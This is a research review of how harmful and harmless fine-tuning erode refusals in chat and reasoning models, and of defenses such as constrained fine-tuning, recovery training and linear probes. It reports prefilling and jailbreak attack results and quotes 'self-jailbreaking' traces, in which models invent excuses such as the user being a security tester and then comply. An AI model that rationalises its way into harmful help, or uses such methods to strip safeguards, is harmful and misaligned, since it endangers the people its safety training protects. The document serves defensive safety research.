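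Here s is the first t − 1 tokens from the fine-tuned model, v ranges over the possible next tokens, and (s, v) is s followed by v.

The identity follows from letting the fine-tuned model write the first t tokens and the reference model write the rest. The refusal rate is the reference model's when t is 0 and the fine-tuned model's when t is the full length. Each term in the sum is the change in the refusal rate when the fine-tuned model writes one more token before the reference model continues.

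A position contributes nothing to the change in refusals if fine-tuning hasn't changed its next-token distribution, or if the reference model would refuse equally often after any of the likely next tokens. Suppose fine-tuning moves 7 percentage points of probability from one token to another, about the most that a divergence of 0.01 nats allows. If the reference model refuses 90% of the time after the old token and 10% after the new one, refusals fall by 5.6 points. If it refuses 90% of the time after both, refusals don't fall.

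Many weak influences can add up. If each word choice changes the chance of refusal by only 0.1 percentage points, 4,995 such shifts lower the refusal rate by about 35 points, while 320 lower it by about 2. The shifts add up this way only if nearly all of them favor compliance. Training on harmful traces might push them all in that direction, whereas changes in style would probably mostly cancel out.

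The closest measurement of how much a few tokens influence the outcome comes from mathematics. Meng and colleagues had a base model write solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but let its trained version choose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. Changing an average of 38 tokens per solution, less than 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained version. In the opposite experiment, 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower the trained version's accuracy to 8%.

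Most of the replacement tokens from the base model looked reasonable, and accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew. Only a small share of positions therefore affected accuracy, but there were many more of them than fit in a five-token window. Refusal may depend on fewer positions, because a single phrase can determine whether the model refuses, while solving a competition problem takes many correct choices.

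### Training on traces or on answers alone

Trace length matters most when the training examples contain traces, because every token of a harmful trace is then a training target. In a 5,000-token example, 4,995 of the targets come after the first five positions.

In practice, developers fine-tune models on data both with and without reasoning traces. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the language model Mellum 2, fine-tuned from the same checkpoint and data mix. For the version that answers directly, the developers discarded all reasoning and trained on the assistant's answers. For the reasoning version, they trained on the last answer and its trace, and left out conversations that had no trace.

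When the fine-tuning data contain only answers, the model has no examples of what to write in its trace. Fine-tuning can still change the trace, because all positions share the same weights, but it doesn't directly teach the model to turn toward compliance at a particular sentence. Multiplying a typical per-position divergence by the trace's length would therefore exaggerate the risk, because it treats every position as if it had been trained directly.

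A third option keeps the trace in the model's input but leaves it out of the loss. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training on both the trace and the answer. When the loss covered only the answer, Qwen3-8B-Base produced the required tags around its reasoning and answer on 59% of grade-school math problems, compared with nearly 100% when the loss covered both. Seeing a trace in the input thus taught the model much less about writing one. But the base model still had to learn the format, so the result doesn't show how stable an existing reasoning model's traces would be.

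### How loss averaging changes the weight of early tokens

Training programs often average the loss over tokens instead of adding it up. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a common form:

L = − (1 / Σᵢ wᵢ) × Σᵢ wᵢ × log P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The mask wᵢ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. For a 5,000-token trace with a 325-token answer, each token has a weight of 1/5,325 if all tokens count. If only the answer tokens count, each has a weight of 1/325, about 16 times as much, and the trace tokens have a weight of 0.

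Within one example, averaging divides every token's loss by the same number, so it doesn't change how much the opening counts relative to the rest. It also shrinks the gradient, but Qi and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels a constant factor by dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size.

The averaging method matters more when a batch mixes short and long examples. Suppose a batch contains one 325-token answer and one 5,000-token output. If the program averages over all 5,325 tokens together, the first five tokens of each example make up 0.19% of the total weight. If it averages each example separately and then averages the two results, those ten tokens make up 0.82%, nearly all of it from the short example. The same data can therefore train the opening tokens more or less strongly, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with safety.

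A long trace can also dilute the weight of a short but important part of the output in the training loss. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model to reason about a prompt and then label it safe or unsafe. They averaged the loss separately over the reasoning, the label and other components, then added the averages, so that the label's weight didn't depend on the length of the reasoning. They attribute most of the method's benefit to this separation rather than to the exact weights.

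A first-token defense could lose strength in the same way. If it adds a penalty at five positions and averages that penalty over the whole output, the penalty shrinks about 15-fold when the output grows from 325 to 5,000 tokens. Averaging over just the five positions would prevent this. Constrained fine-tuning avoids the problem because it reduces each token's own training signal instead of adding a separate penalty.

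Token counts are only a rough guide to what training changes, because gradients are small where the model already predicts the next token well. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that, in models trained on long traces, most tokens had a low loss and a small group with a high loss supplied most of the training signal. The most frequent tokens in that group were words that mark a logical transition or a change of direction. If harmful traces follow the same pattern, much of their training signal would come from points where the reasoning can change direction, often far beyond the opening. The study examined problem solving, so applying its findings to refusals is a guess.

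### Measuring the influence of each position

A curve of per-token KL divergence would show where in the output fine-tuning changed a reasoning model. Researchers estimate the divergence from samples because there are too many possible outputs to sum over. The simplest estimate averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for whole outputs, but it is noisy and can even be negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) calculate the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each position of a sampled output and add up the results. They prove that this estimate has the same expected value as the simplest one and is never noisier. The values at each position also give the curve, but they don't measure how much each position affects refusals.

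Substituting tokens comes closer to measuring their influence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces one token of a correct solution at a time and counts the token as critical if the final answer becomes wrong. A safety version would check whether the model still refuses, and would need many completions per substitution because a single output can't show a small change in the refusal rate.

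The most useful test for first-token constraints would have the reference model write the first k tokens of a response to a harmful request, and a model that has undergone ordinary harmful fine-tuning write the rest. Repeating this for values of k such as 0, 5, 20 and 100 shows how many of the reference model's tokens it takes to restore refusals. If five tokens restore most of them, a first-token constraint has a good chance of working on that model. If it takes several hundred, even an exact copy of the first few tokens isn't enough. The test can't replace constrained training, which would also change how the model continues, but it requires no new training run.

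One can measure the terms of the identity for the refusal rate by swapping the roles, so that the fine-tuned model writes the first k tokens and the reference model writes the rest. A steep drop in refusals between two values of k would show that fine-tuning does the most damage at the positions between them.

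## What fine-tuning does to reasoning models in experiments

Fine-tuning on harmful answers can remove nearly all of a reasoning model's refusals. Chat models can also stop refusing harmful requests when they are trained to reason on harmless math and science problems. Nobody appears to have published a test of fine-tuning a reasoning model with a constraint on its first tokens, so the existing experiments don't show whether the constraint would prevent these losses.

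### Harmful answers without traces

In *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 240 harmful questions and answers that contained no reasoning traces. For comparison, they fine-tuned the chat model Mistral-7B in the same way. They then gave both models 100 new harmful requests in six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and disinformation.

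| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 78% |

The reasoning traces changed too, although the training data contained none. Before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model usually recognized that a request was harmful in the first steps of its trace. Sometimes it started working on the request, then considered safety later and refused. After fine-tuning, it rarely mentioned safety, and when it did, later reasoning overrode the concern. In some traces, the model gave itself a profession, such as cybersecurity expert, and reasoned in that role.

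A first-token constraint does not directly protect the trace when the training examples contain only answers. The trace can then lose its safety reasoning even though the model never trained on a harmful trace. The constraint might still help indirectly, because reducing the updates from the opening of the answer could also limit the damage to the trace.

Xu and colleagues read the traces and describe them, but don't count how often safety thoughts appeared or where. We therefore can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning mainly changed the opening of the trace or its later sentences. They first used a language model to grade the answers, but it missed many harmful ones, so they graded by hand. The rates therefore depend on what the graders counted as harmful.

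The starting rate of 2% is surprisingly low for this model. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found that the unmodified model refused only 45.4% of the requests in StrongREJECT, and Yin and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 32.0% on JailbreakBench. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that many open-weight reasoning models comply with harmful requests without any fine-tuning. Different requests and grading rules could explain much of the disagreement, but on a harder test the model would have refused fewer requests to begin with, leaving fewer refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

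### Harmless reasoning data

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied how learning to reason from harmless data affects a model's refusals. They tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Three were different sizes of s1.1, made by supervised training of the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct on 1,000 science, math and puzzle problems with reasoning traces. The others included two distilled DeepSeek models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and two models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

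On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the reasoning models had attack success rates between 60% and 95%, while the models they were fine-tuned from had rates below 5%.

GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5. Yong and Bach counted any score of 2 or higher as harmful, including mostly unhelpful answers with one useful detail, while Qi and colleagues counted only scores of 5. Yong and Bach also fixed the reasoning trace at 500 tokens, so the models might behave differently when its length isn't fixed.

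In many of the harmful outputs, the trace contained an argument for complying. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card information from a store, s1.1-7B wrote in its trace that this was a serious crime, but then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defenses. Its answer gave the plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies an excuse that a user would otherwise have to invent. Other common excuses were that the request was hypothetical, fictional or educational.

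Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks had at least one self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace. Self-jailbreaking is therefore common, but at least 40% of each model's harmful answers came without it.

The models seemed to recognize the harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their traces. That figure is partly a result of the method, since the sentence-labeling instructions define self-jailbreaking as making excuses despite understanding the harm. Yong and Bach also asked the models directly whether each request was safe, and the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the requests. But every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

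The models probably didn't copy these excuses from their reasoning data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training set for frequent phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none.

Reasoning training doesn't always weaken refusals. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that models generally became less safe after fine-tuning on logic and commonsense problems, but OLMo2-1B gave about 4% to 5% fewer harmful responses on HEx-PHI. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* also found that some models became less safe but others didn't.

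### Hidden states before and after an excuse

Yong and Bach extracted two directions from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model behind s1.1-7B, to find out what the excuses do inside the model. The compliance direction was the difference between the model's average states when it was instructed to help with everything and when it was instructed to refuse everything. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, by instructing the model to call every request harmful or every request harmless. The two directions were nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

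At the last token of a harmful prompt, the chat model's state pointed strongly away from compliance, while the state of s1.1-7B pointed toward it. Reasoning training had therefore changed the model's internal response to the request before it generated any text.

Yong and Bach then measured how single sentences in the trace moved the hidden states, using 102 cases of self-jailbreaking that they had labeled by hand. They stopped the model at the excuse and regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse. Everything before the sentence stayed the same, so any difference in the hidden states comes from that sentence.

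| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated, without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that excuses shift the model's internal state in the middle of a trace. It doesn't show how many answers would have become refusals without the excuse, because the comparison measures hidden states and not final answers. The harmfulness scores also need careful interpretation, because the same harmful prompts scored as safe or unsafe before the trace began, depending on how Yong and Bach computed the harmfulness direction. The scores dropped after excuses in both cases.

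In a further experiment, Yong and Bach also examined the model's answers. They added the perceived-harmfulness direction to the hidden states right after the excuse. Without this intervention, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. The stronger the intervention, the more often the model refused. The model can therefore still refuse after its trace has turned toward compliance, at least when someone changes its hidden states in this way.

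One published trace shows how far these sentences can be from the opening. The user asks for help with a website that promotes white supremacy. The model doesn't mention that this is illegal in many places until its sixth sentence, and it suggests an educational purpose in the seventh, after 85 words. Protecting the first five tokens would cover neither sentence. But the trace also starts with "Alright, so I need to figure out how to create", and in the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, taking on the task in the first person often led to compliance. The excuse may have led the model to comply, or the opening may have made an excuse likely. To find out which, researchers would have to regenerate the trace from both points and compare the answers.

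When Yong and Bach added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful requests, the original Qwen chat model complied with requests it would otherwise refuse, and so did chat models from other families. This weakens the case for protecting only the opening of the final answer, because the reference model here would be the same Qwen chat model, and it might also comply after such sentences in a reasoning trace. However, the test put the sentences in the user's message, and the model might respond differently to them in a trace.

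### The effect of a few safety examples

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the Qwen chat model, adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the original 1,000 problems. In each example, the trace contains a usage policy and an explanation of why the request violates it, followed by a refusal. They did the same with a Llama-3-8B model. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama-3-8B reasoning model | With 50 safety examples |
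|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT with prefilling | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

This is a large effect from less than 5% of the training data, and s1.1-7B kept its scores on math and science questions. Disguised requests remained harder to defend against. Using all 1,000 examples from the safety dataset lowered the rate on WildJailbreak only to 21.4%, compared with 24.6% for the Llama model with 50 examples. Yong and Bach conclude that the training data should also include adversarial requests. They didn't test whether the safer models more often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

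About 37% of the safe outputs from the retrained s1.1-7B still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score at the end of the prompt was also lower than before retraining. A self-jailbreaking sentence therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and the model's state when it starts the trace seems to affect whether such a sentence leads it to comply.

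These 50 examples protected against accidental loss of refusals during harmless training. Nobody tried to remove the refusals afterward with harmful data, so the result doesn't show how well the examples would protect against an attack.

### The missing test of constrained fine-tuning

The test may be missing partly because of how researchers usually study harmful fine-tuning. In the common procedure, as *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes it, they train an instruction-tuned model on safety data, then fine-tune it on an ordinary task with harmful requests and responses mixed in. A defense that performs well in this procedure may never have been tested on reasoning traces. *TamperBench* (2026) is much broader, with 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, but it covers defenses that developers apply before releasing a model. Constrained fine-tuning is applied later, while the model is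 being trained on a customer's data.

Research is also lacking on fine-tuning with harmful examples that include reasoning traces. Xu and colleagues used harmful answers without traces, and Yong and Bach studied training on harmless problems, often with traces. No study appears to have compared the same reasoning model after training on harmful examples with and without traces. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference, because altering the traces in otherwise correct training examples changed models' behavior on unrelated tasks.

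Measurements by token position would also help, and they already exist for chat models. *DataShield* (2026), which describes a way to filter out harmless-looking training examples that weaken safety, measured per-token KL divergence on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the examples the method rated low-risk stayed close to the original model.

The closest published measurement for reasoning models covers whole outputs. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On ordinary questions about right and wrong, the total KL divergence was about 410 for s1.1-1.5B and 27 for a distilled DeepSeek model. The instruction tuning that turned the base model into the chat model produced a divergence of only 9.

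A total divergence this large can reflect new refusals as well as lost ones. In the same study, reasoning models with supervised training like that of s1.1 refused 83% of these harmless ethics questions on average, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. They also wrote more toxic text. Most of the divergence may come simply from writing a reasoning trace.

A direct test would also have to account for outputs that run out of tokens before reaching an answer. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), this almost never happened with an unmodified Qwen reasoning model. After fine-tuning on entirely harmless medical data, the model ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the test questions. After fine-tuning on entirely harmful data, it did so on 40%, too small a difference to distinguish the two. If graders count unfinished outputs as safe, the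 attack success rate falls even though the model hasn't refused, so a defense that lengthens reasoning traces could look more effective than it is.

The evidence is indirect, but constraining the start of the answer probably isn't enough when the model is trained only on answers, because fine-tuning can still change its reasoning traces. The change in s1.1-7B at the end of the prompt also suggests that matching a few output tokens could leave the model's internal tendency to comply intact.

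Constrained fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues used to block the early shift in chat models, could still work in reasoning models. If most harmful traces depend on an opening that the reference model rarely writes, constraining the first five tokens might preserve many refusals despite the changes to later tokens.

### Are reasoning models more fragile, or more capable once they comply?

A reasoning model could produce more harmful answers after fine-tuning because it loses its refusals more easily, or because it is better at carrying out the request. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* separates these causes by removing a model's safeguards, then measuring its compliance and knowledge separately. An attack success rate that counts only useful harmful answers reflects both causes.

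In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the reasoning model's 96% attack success rate and Mistral's 78% seems to come mostly from a difference in ability. They attribute Mistral's lower rate mainly to answers that missed the point of complex requests. They also say they removed outputs in which the reasoning model hadn't understood the question. If they counted Mistral's irrelevant answers as failed attacks, the comparison was biased toward a higher rate for the reasoning model. With 100 requests per model, chance alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap, but the gap isn't good evidence that the reasoning model's refusals are weaker.

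Halloran offers a better comparison, with three pairs of chat and reasoning models. Halloran trained each model on the same 5,000 examples, presumably without reasoning traces. Of these examples, 2% were harmful and the rest were passages for the model to complete. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that each model refused.

| Pair | Chat: before | Chat: after | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: after |
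|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 81.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 45.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 39.3% | 28.8% |

In every pair, fine-tuning removed more refusals from the chat model than from the reasoning model, partly because the chat model refused more requests to begin with. In the Qwen3 pair, where both models refused most requests at first, the reasoning model refused more often than the chat model after fine-tuning. The other two reasoning models are DeepSeek's distilled ones, and their lower initial refusal rates may reflect how much safety training they received rather than reasoning itself. These results give no sign that fine-tuning removes refusals more easily from reasoning models, although fine-tuning on harmful data that includes reasoning traces might have a different effect.

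Fine-tuning can also remove most refusals from much larger reasoning models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a secondary source, cites an April 2026 paper in which fine-tuning lowered Kimi K2.5's refusals on HarmBench from 100% to 5%. Without a matching chat model for comparison, this result shows that the model is vulnerable, but not that reasoning models are more fragile than chat models.

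To measure ability, Halloran had each model write prompts meant to trick two other chat models into answering harmful requests. The success rates below are averages over the three pairs and both target models. The last row uses a method that removes the refusal direction from a model's weights without training.

| State of the attacking model | Chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50% | 62% |
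| After harmful fine-tuning | 61% | 46% |
| After removing the refusal direction | 62% | 72% |

For every pair and target, the reasoning model was the better attacker, both before any change and after losing the refusal direction. Reasoning models became the worse attackers after harmful fine-tuning, probably because it damaged the models' abilities. The distilled Llama model, for example, made factual errors in 91% of its summaries after fine-tuning, up from 25%.

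The advantage also depends on the task. With the refusal direction removed, all three chat models helped with more cyberattack requests than their reasoning counterparts. Reasoning can therefore make a model without refusals more dangerous, but only if the method that removes the refusals leaves the reasoning intact. Harmful training data that includes reasoning traces might damage the reasoning less than the data in these experiments did.

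## Training models to return to a refusal mid-response

A constraint on the first tokens does little once a model's output has turned toward compliance. Recovery training instead teaches a model to return to a refusal after it has begun to comply. This could suit reasoning models, which may turn toward compliance hundreds of tokens into a trace.

Most experiments test recovery only against prefilling, which inserts text into the response without changing the model's weights. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the recovery, so a model that does well in these experiments can still lose its ability to recover after a short round of fine-tuning.

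### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built each recovery example from a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful response, then trains to write the refusal. The combined text breaks off in the middle of a harmful instruction and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request". The training minimizes

L(θ) = 0.2 × E[ −log P_θ(r | x, h₁…h_k) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log P_θ(y′ | x′) ]

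where E is an average over the training data. In the first term, k is 0 half the time and otherwise a random whole number from 1 to 100. The examples with k = 0 preserve the ordinary refusal at the start of a response. The harmful tokens are only input, so the loss doesn't train the model to write them. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ and the responses y′ that the original model gave to them, which keeps the model's normal behavior in place.

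The safety data consist of only 256 of these triplets. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy that no longer refused after fine-tuning generated the harmful responses. After ten passes over this data, attack success rates on HEx-PHI had fallen steeply.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
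| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix on the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples at unusual settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The per-token KL divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens of harmful answers, so the alignment did become deeper. The quality of ordinary responses barely changed, as the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

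Where a refusal appears in a training example seems to matter more than how many refusals the data contains, since the same chat model remained vulnerable to prefilling after Lyu and colleagues trained it on additional ordinary refusals.

### What fine-tuning does to a recovery-trained model

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on the same datasets they had used on the original model. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI without prefilling.

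| Fine-tuning data | Original model, ordinary | Recovery-trained, ordinary | Original model, constrained | Recovery-trained, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

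Recovery training prevents most of the damage from training on harmless data, but training on harmful data still breaks the model's safety more than half the time. A recovery example raises the probability of a refusal after k harmful tokens, while a harmful training answer raises the probability of the next harmful token instead, and does so at every position in the answer.

Constrained fine-tuning protects far better than recovery training here, and Qi and colleagues found no consistent gain from combining the two. However, the combination depends less on the warm-up. After constrained fine-tuning on harmful examples without a warm-up, attacks succeed 29.1% of the time against the original model and 9.4% of the time against the recovery-trained model.

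Recovery training might be more useful when combined with a constraint on later tokens. The constraint barely affects these tokens in an ordinary chat model, which already gives the later tokens of a harmful answer a fairly high probability. A recovery-trained model gives them a lower probability because it puts more on a refusal. Suppose it gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.001 and fine-tuning raises this to 0.5. At β = 0.1, the published setting for tokens after the fifth, the token keeps 70% of its normal training weight, but at β = 0.5 it keeps only 9%. Qi and colleagues report no test of a moderate constraint on the whole response with the recovery-trained model.

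Their results also don't show whether the fine-tuned models could still recover, because the tests didn't insert harmful text into the response. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment*, using a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT trained to recover. When they inserted the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, that rate fell to about 10%.

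A model could therefore keep refusing plain requests after harmless fine-tuning while losing most of its ability to recover. No one has shown both effects in the same model, because Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Zhang and colleagues measured the collapse in Gemma. Still, a provider that relies on recovery training should repeat the prefilling test after every customer's fine-tuning run, even if the customer's data look harmless.

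### Completing unfinished safety training

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* treats weak refusals at later positions as a sign of unfinished training. It argues that the training signal is weaker there because later tokens depend on longer contexts, which supposedly dilutes their gradients, and because early tokens influence all later predictions and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

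The argument about dilution fits current language models poorly, because a transformer uses the same number of layers to compute its prediction at every position. The argument about influence is sound, but it doesn't show that training changes the early predictions most, because all positions share the same weights. The proof by Lyu and colleagues gives a more exact account but relies on strong assumptions.

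To find where safety training is unfinished, the researchers compare the safety-trained model with its base model at each position and list the tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability, which they call base-favored tokens. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful terms. In harmful contexts, they count about 45 at the first few positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

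These counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to 1, so any change to a distribution leaves some tokens more probable under the base model. Even if safety training had worked perfectly and put all the probability on "I", nearly every other token would be more probable under the base model.

A more convincing experiment changed the model's choices. At each step, the researchers lowered tokens' raw scores in proportion to the base model's preference for them. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ability benchmarks moved by less than two points. The penalty amplifies differences between the base model and the safety-trained model, so safety training must have left some preference for refusing after the inserted tokens, but one too weak to prevail without the penalty.

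Running a second model for every token is expensive, so the researchers trained the effect into the weights. The model imitates a teacher whose raw scores are

teacher = 1.2 × safety-trained model − 0.2 × base model

which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. A further loss term penalizes large raw scores for the top 100 base-favored tokens on 330 harmful request–answer pairs.

The researchers tested the result with prefilling and, separately, after one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. They call the measure after fine-tuning a "rejection rate", but in the table it is used as a rate of harmful answers, so lower is better.

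| Model | Prefilling success: original | Prefilling success: completed | Harmful after Dolly: original | Harmful after Dolly: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The method helps all four models, though prefilling attacks still often succeed against Qwen-2.5. On Llama-2, Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery examples work about as well, with a prefilling success rate of 0.8% and the same 4.4% after fine-tuning. These results support deeper alignment in general more than the theory about base-favored tokens. They also come only from harmless data, which was the easier case in Qi and colleagues' tests.

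The researchers also used the method to repair models after the Dolly fine-tuning. The rate of harmful answers fell to 1.0% or less in three models. Prefilling still succeeded 44.5% of the time, close to the 47.4% before any fine-tuning. The repair thus restored the original refusals without making them much harder to bypass with prefilling.

### From 100 tokens of practice to thousands

A model trained to recover from at most 100 harmful tokens may not recover from 2,000. Qi and colleagues inserted at most 40 tokens, well within the range their model was trained on.

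Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could return to a refusal much later in a response. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length, collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and inserted the first part of each, up to 2,500 tokens, into the tested model's response. A model passed if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

With 500 tokens inserted, the recovery-trained Gemma model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training therefore still partly works when the inserted text is five times as long as the longest it used, but the refusal rate keeps falling as the text gets longer.

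This is discouraging for reasoning traces with thousands of tokens, but the test doesn't exactly match that case. The inserted text is a committed harmful answer, whereas a trace often weighs reasons for and against helping, which might make it easier for the model to return to a refusal. The test also counts a recovery after the 50-token limit as a failure.

Models could be trained on longer prefixes, since the training objective doesn't limit k to 100. Zhang and colleagues expect this to become an arms race in which attackers insert more text. They also note that recovery training rewards an abrupt break from the preceding text, which conflicts with the smooth continuation that ordinary instruction-following training rewards. That conflict would help explain why a few training steps on harmless instructions can undo the recovery training.

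### Reading a safety signal at any depth

Zhang and colleagues interrupt the model's response instead of training the model to recover. A chat model's input has a short marker, called the assistant header, between the user's request and the response. Safety training teaches the model to refuse right after this marker, so the researchers insert it again in the middle of a response. The procedure has two versions, which start the same way.

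1. At regular intervals, the program makes a temporary copy of the response so far, reusing the stored computations.
2. It appends the assistant header to the copy.
3. In the version called rethinking, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If they contain a refusal, the program returns the refusal and stops the original response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues.
4. In the version with a linear probe, the model writes nothing. The probe reads the hidden state at one token of the header, and the program stops the response if it looks harmful.

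With 500 harmful tokens inserted, rethinking made the original Gemma model refuse 79% to 94% of the time. The probe caught at least 99.7% of cases and stayed near 100% with 2,500 tokens, in every open-weight model tested, including a distilled DeepSeek model in which rethinking worked poorly. A model's internal state can therefore clearly indicate that its text is harmful even when the model wouldn't refuse. The probe flagged 0% to 1.8% of Gemma's responses on seven ordinary benchmarks, and 0.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

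The near-perfect scores on inserted text may be somewhat too high. A jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful examples that trained the probe and the harmful text in the test, so the probe could have learned that model's style. But style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked when the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. Across four jailbreak attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 76.5% to 2.0% for Gemma and from 47.0% to 1.5% for Llama-2.

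The signal also survives fine-tuning fairly well. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, the probe still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's responses with 100 inserted tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% for Gemma and nearly 100% for Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests only on the two chat models, so the results don't show whether the signal survives in a fine-tuned reasoning model.

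The one conspicuous weak spot is AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites a request as a readable jailbreak prompt. Its success rate against Gemma with the probe rose from 2% to 34% after 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and to 42% after 200 steps. Switching off the LoRA weights while computing the header's hidden state lowered the two rates after fine-tuning to 16% and 28%.

Oddly, harmless data hurts the probe more than harmful data does. The scoring may partly explain this, because an attack counts as successful whenever the probe doesn't stop the response. If the fine-tuned model misunderstood the elaborate prompt and wrote something harmless, the probe would correctly let it pass, but the attack would still count as successful.

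Both versions work only when the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the checks. Neither restores the model's own refusals. For a hosted fine-tuning service, the probe has an advantage over recovery training because it can still work after the customer's training removes the recovery behavior, as long as the signal it reads remains.

### Recovery inside the reasoning trace

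A reasoning model usually has to recover from its own trace. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* first measures how strongly models follow reasoning that another model started. On StrongREJECT requests, the researchers inserted the first 200 words of another model's trace and let the tested model finish. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the table gives the share it judged safe. The inserted reasoning comes from either the smallest distilled DeepSeek model, which is the least safe, or the largest, which is the safest.

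| Tested model | Nothing inserted | From the 1.5B model | From the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
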